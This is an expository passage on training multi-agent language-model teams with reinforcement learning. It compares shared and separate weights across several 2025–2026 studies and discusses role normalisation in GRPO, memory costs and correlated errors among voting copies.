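When roles share a model, each role's input starts with a role prompt, an instruction that describes its job. Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, trained one agent to plan how to solve a maths problem and another to carry out the plan. In their version with shared weights $\theta$, the two policies are

$$\pi_{\text{plan}}(a\mid h)=\pi_\theta(a\mid S_{\text{plan}},h),\qquad \pi_{\text{solve}}(a\mid h)=\pi_\theta(a\mid S_{\text{solve}},h),$$

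where $S_{\text{plan}}$ and $S_{\text{solve}}$ are the role prompts. This is a shared policy with agent labels, except that the label is a piece of text. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) do the same with a planner and the workers that use tools for it.

A pretrained language model can usually follow a role prompt before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a network given a numeric agent label has to learn from scratch what the label means. A role can also be added by writing a new prompt, without adding inputs to the network.

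Agents in different roles are heterogeneous, even if their weights are identical, because they receive different information and their outputs are used for different things. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Stronger Together*) demonstrated this with a path-finding task on a grid. One agent wrote code to find a path, and the other checked the result and chose the moves. Each had its own copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights. After training, the pair solved 96% of the tasks. Swapping their weights, which would have made no difference if the agents were exchangeable, reduced this to 6%.

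Agents with the same role can be homogeneous. If three copies of a model get the same prompt and question, only the random sampling of tokens makes their answers differ.

### One training round

*UnityMAS-O* (2026) is a training framework in which the designer specifies a mapping $\phi$ from roles to models. A training round has five steps:

1. A central controller takes a batch of problems and works out which role acts next on each.
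2. If the coder is next, the controller sends the problem and the work so far to the group of processors that runs the model $\phi(\text{coder})$.
3. That group generates the text and returns it to the controller. It keeps the token probabilities, which it needs for the update.
4. The controller passes the text to the next role or to a tool, works out the rewards, and sends each reward to the group that produced the text.
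5. Each group makes a PPO-style update to its own model, using only the text and rewards of the roles assigned to it.

In one example, a planner and a coder make up to three attempts at a program. A tool tests each attempt, and after each of the first two, a reflector comments on what went wrong. Suppose the three programs pass 40%, 70% and 60% of the tests. The planner and coder each earn 0.4 for the first attempt. The reflector's first comment and the second plan and program each earn 0.3, the improvement over the first attempt. The reflector's second comment and the third plan and program each earn −0.1, the change from the second attempt.

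The team has now produced three plans, three programs and two comments. The mapping doesn't change their rewards, only which model learns from them:

| Mapping | Outputs each model learns from |
|---|---|
| One model for all roles | 8 |
| Planner and reflector share, coder separate | 5 and 3 |
| One model per role | 3, 3 and 2 |

### An early advantage for sharing that disappeared

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. The team attempts the same problem several times, and an attempt with reward $R$ gets the advantage $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across these attempts. In the plain version, every role in an attempt gets the same advantage.

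Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that this can make some roles' updates far too large. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the steps at which role $k$ acted. Apart from a correction that they expect to be small, normalising by the whole group multiplies the average squared size of that role's gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

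Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, and the search agent acts only twice, once in the failed attempt and once in a successful one. Then $\mu=0.9$, $\sigma^2=0.09$, $\mu_k=0.5$ and $\sigma_k^2=0.25$, so the factor is about 4.6. If each role uses its own mean and standard deviation, the factor is 1.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a team that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. With plain GRPO and 7-billion-weight (7B) models, the shared model averaged 41.5% and separate models 28.0%, because the separately trained team had learned not to call its search agent. With normalisation by role, the shared model scored 42.5% and the separate models 43.8%, so the large advantage of sharing under plain GRPO had come from the training method.

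### Scores with better normalisation

The table compares shared and separate weights using training methods that normalise by role. The last six rows come from *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where three voters answer a question and an aggregator gives the final answer. In the "separate" version of that setup, the aggregator has its own weights but the three voters still share one set. All scores are percentages, and those from Zhao and colleagues are averages over three tests.

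| Source | Task | Model size | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | coding | 1.7B | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| | coding | 8B | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| | maths | 1.7B | 24.3 | 22.3 |
| | maths | 8B | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | maths | 4B | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| | maths | 8B | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| | search | 3B | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| | search | 7B | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | maths, voting | 0.6B | 28.3 | 28.5 |
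| | maths, voting | 1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| | maths, voting | 4B | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| | coding, voting | 0.6B | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| | coding, voting | 1.7B | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| | coding, voting | 4B | 29.7 | 32.2 |

Separate weights scored higher than shared weights in twelve of the fourteen rows, but often by very little. Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once and treat differences below about two points as ties. In the games and planning tasks of Zhao and colleagues, the two were within two points of each other on average.

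Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate weights suit coding because writing programs and writing tests are very different jobs, whereas in maths the roles overlap and can learn from each other's data. Their 8B results don't fit this explanation well, since separate weights won in maths too. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, because in maths the larger model did better with separate weights in Zhao's experiments and with shared weights in Feng's. Zhao and colleagues also report that separate weights gave the 1.7B model a 3.05-point advantage in coding, but that figure matches the average of only two of their three tests. The average of all three is 2.4. Some of the tests are also very small. One maths contest has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

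*UnityMAS-O* reports a near tie between shared and "independent" versions on questions that require facts from several documents. With 3B models, the shared version reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.522, and the "independent" version 0.529. The "independent" version used four models for five roles, so its parameters were partially shared.

Wan and colleagues found that models with shared weights learned noticeably faster than those with separate weights on a set of 133 maths problems, although every version eventually got nearly all of them right. The update schedule may account for some of the difference in speed, because the shared version updated both roles at once, while ReMA's standard procedure for separate weights trains one role while the other stays fixed. Mo and colleagues report that their shared model beat single agents by a relative 18.38%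 on average, but this doesn't show that sharing beats separate weights.

### Why the shared model learned slowly

In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, agents with separate weights learned faster than agents with shared weights in nearly every comparison. One cause in maths was that training averaged the loss so that every output had the same total weight, regardless of length. If a voter writes 3,000 tokens and the aggregator writes 30, each of the aggregator's tokens counts 100 times as much as each of the voter's. The gradients of a long output's tokens also partly cancel when averaged. As a result, the aggregator made only one of the four calls but contributed well over a quarter of the shared gradient, and the voters learned slowly.

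When Zeng and colleagues weighted each role by the average length of its outputs, the shared 1.7B voting team learned almost as fast as the separate one and reached about the same peak accuracy. Its accuracy then fell, as it had with separate weights. In the separate version, the voters' weights got three optimiser steps per round, one for each voter, and the aggregator's weights got one. Merging the voters' three steps into one left the learning speed unchanged and delayed the decline. Some of the difference between shared and separate weights therefore comes from how much each role influences the updates, which a designer can change without changing what the roles share.

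Zeng and colleagues also tried training one model to solve problems alone, then putting copies of it in every role. This simpler method often did as well as training the team with separate or shared weights. It isn't parameter sharing in the full sense, because the other roles contributed nothing to the training. In the 4B voting team, this method scored about 71% in maths, compared with 68.2% for separate weights and 59.4% for shared weights.

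The exception was a team in which an evaluator could send answers back for revision. With separate weights, the evaluator learned to return unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. At 1.7B parameters, the team solved 57.6% of maths problems, compared with 49.9% for a single response from the model trained alone. However, letting that model write a longer response closed most of the gap at the two larger sizes.

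### What separate weights cost in memory

At two bytes per weight, a 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so three separate models take up about 42, plus the extra memory for training. Mo and colleagues note that a planner and $K$ workers with their own models need $K+1$ programs to generate text, while a shared model needs one. If the models take turns on the same processors, each swap takes time, which is one reason Wan and colleagues chose to share weights. Zhao and colleagues instead give every model its own processors. Feng and colleagues keep all the models in one pool and remove inactive ones from processor memory.

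With low-rank adapters, separate weights for each role take much less memory. The large pretrained model stays fixed, and each role trains only a small correction to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 64, the size Zeng and colleagues used, has $64\times(4096+4096)=524{,}288$ weights, about 3% as many as the full matrix. In their experiments, the fixed model and the program that generates text took up most of the memory, whether or not the roles shared an adapter.

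Separate weights can also save money, because roles no longer need models of the same size. Feng and colleagues used a 7B model for the agent that decides whether to search further and 3B models for searching and answering. Performance was nearly the same as with three 7B models, while the estimated cost fell by 41.8% and the response time by 31.6%.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Voting and checking work best when agents make different mistakes. Copies of one model with the same prompt sample their answers separately, but from the same probabilities. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and is right 90% of the time on 60 of them. On each of the other 40, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. The table compares a majority vote among copies of this model with a vote among agents that are each right 66% of the time on every question, independently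 of one another.

| Voters | Copies of one model | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 67% | 73% |
| 101 | 60% | over 99.9% |

A larger vote only makes it more certain that the model's most common answer wins, and on 40 questions that answer is wrong.

Checks have the same weakness. If a coder gets 10% of problems wrong and a checker misses a random tenth of those errors, 1% of programs are wrong and get through. If the checker shares the coder's misunderstanding in 60% of those errors, at least 6% get through. In the coding team of Zhao and colleagues, the agents stop once the program passes the tests that one of them wrote. If the coder and the test writer misread the problem the same way, a wrong program can pass a wrong test. Running the program on trusted tests avoids this.

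Researchers have measured correlated errors between different language models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 failed on 160 of them. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common one on a typical question. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer.

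In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, since one pair with no publicly known connection agreed on more than 99% of such questions. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. The study didn't measure copies of the same model, but copies have more in common than different models do, so their errors are probably at least as correlated. Giving each role separate weights may not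 help much if the roles start from the same pretrained model.

The aggregators that Zeng and colleagues trained rarely overruled two voters that made the same mistake, although an aggregator could in principle do so. In the 1.7B maths team, when one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the aggregator chose the right answer in 3 of 25 cases with shared weights and in 4 of 21 with its own weights.
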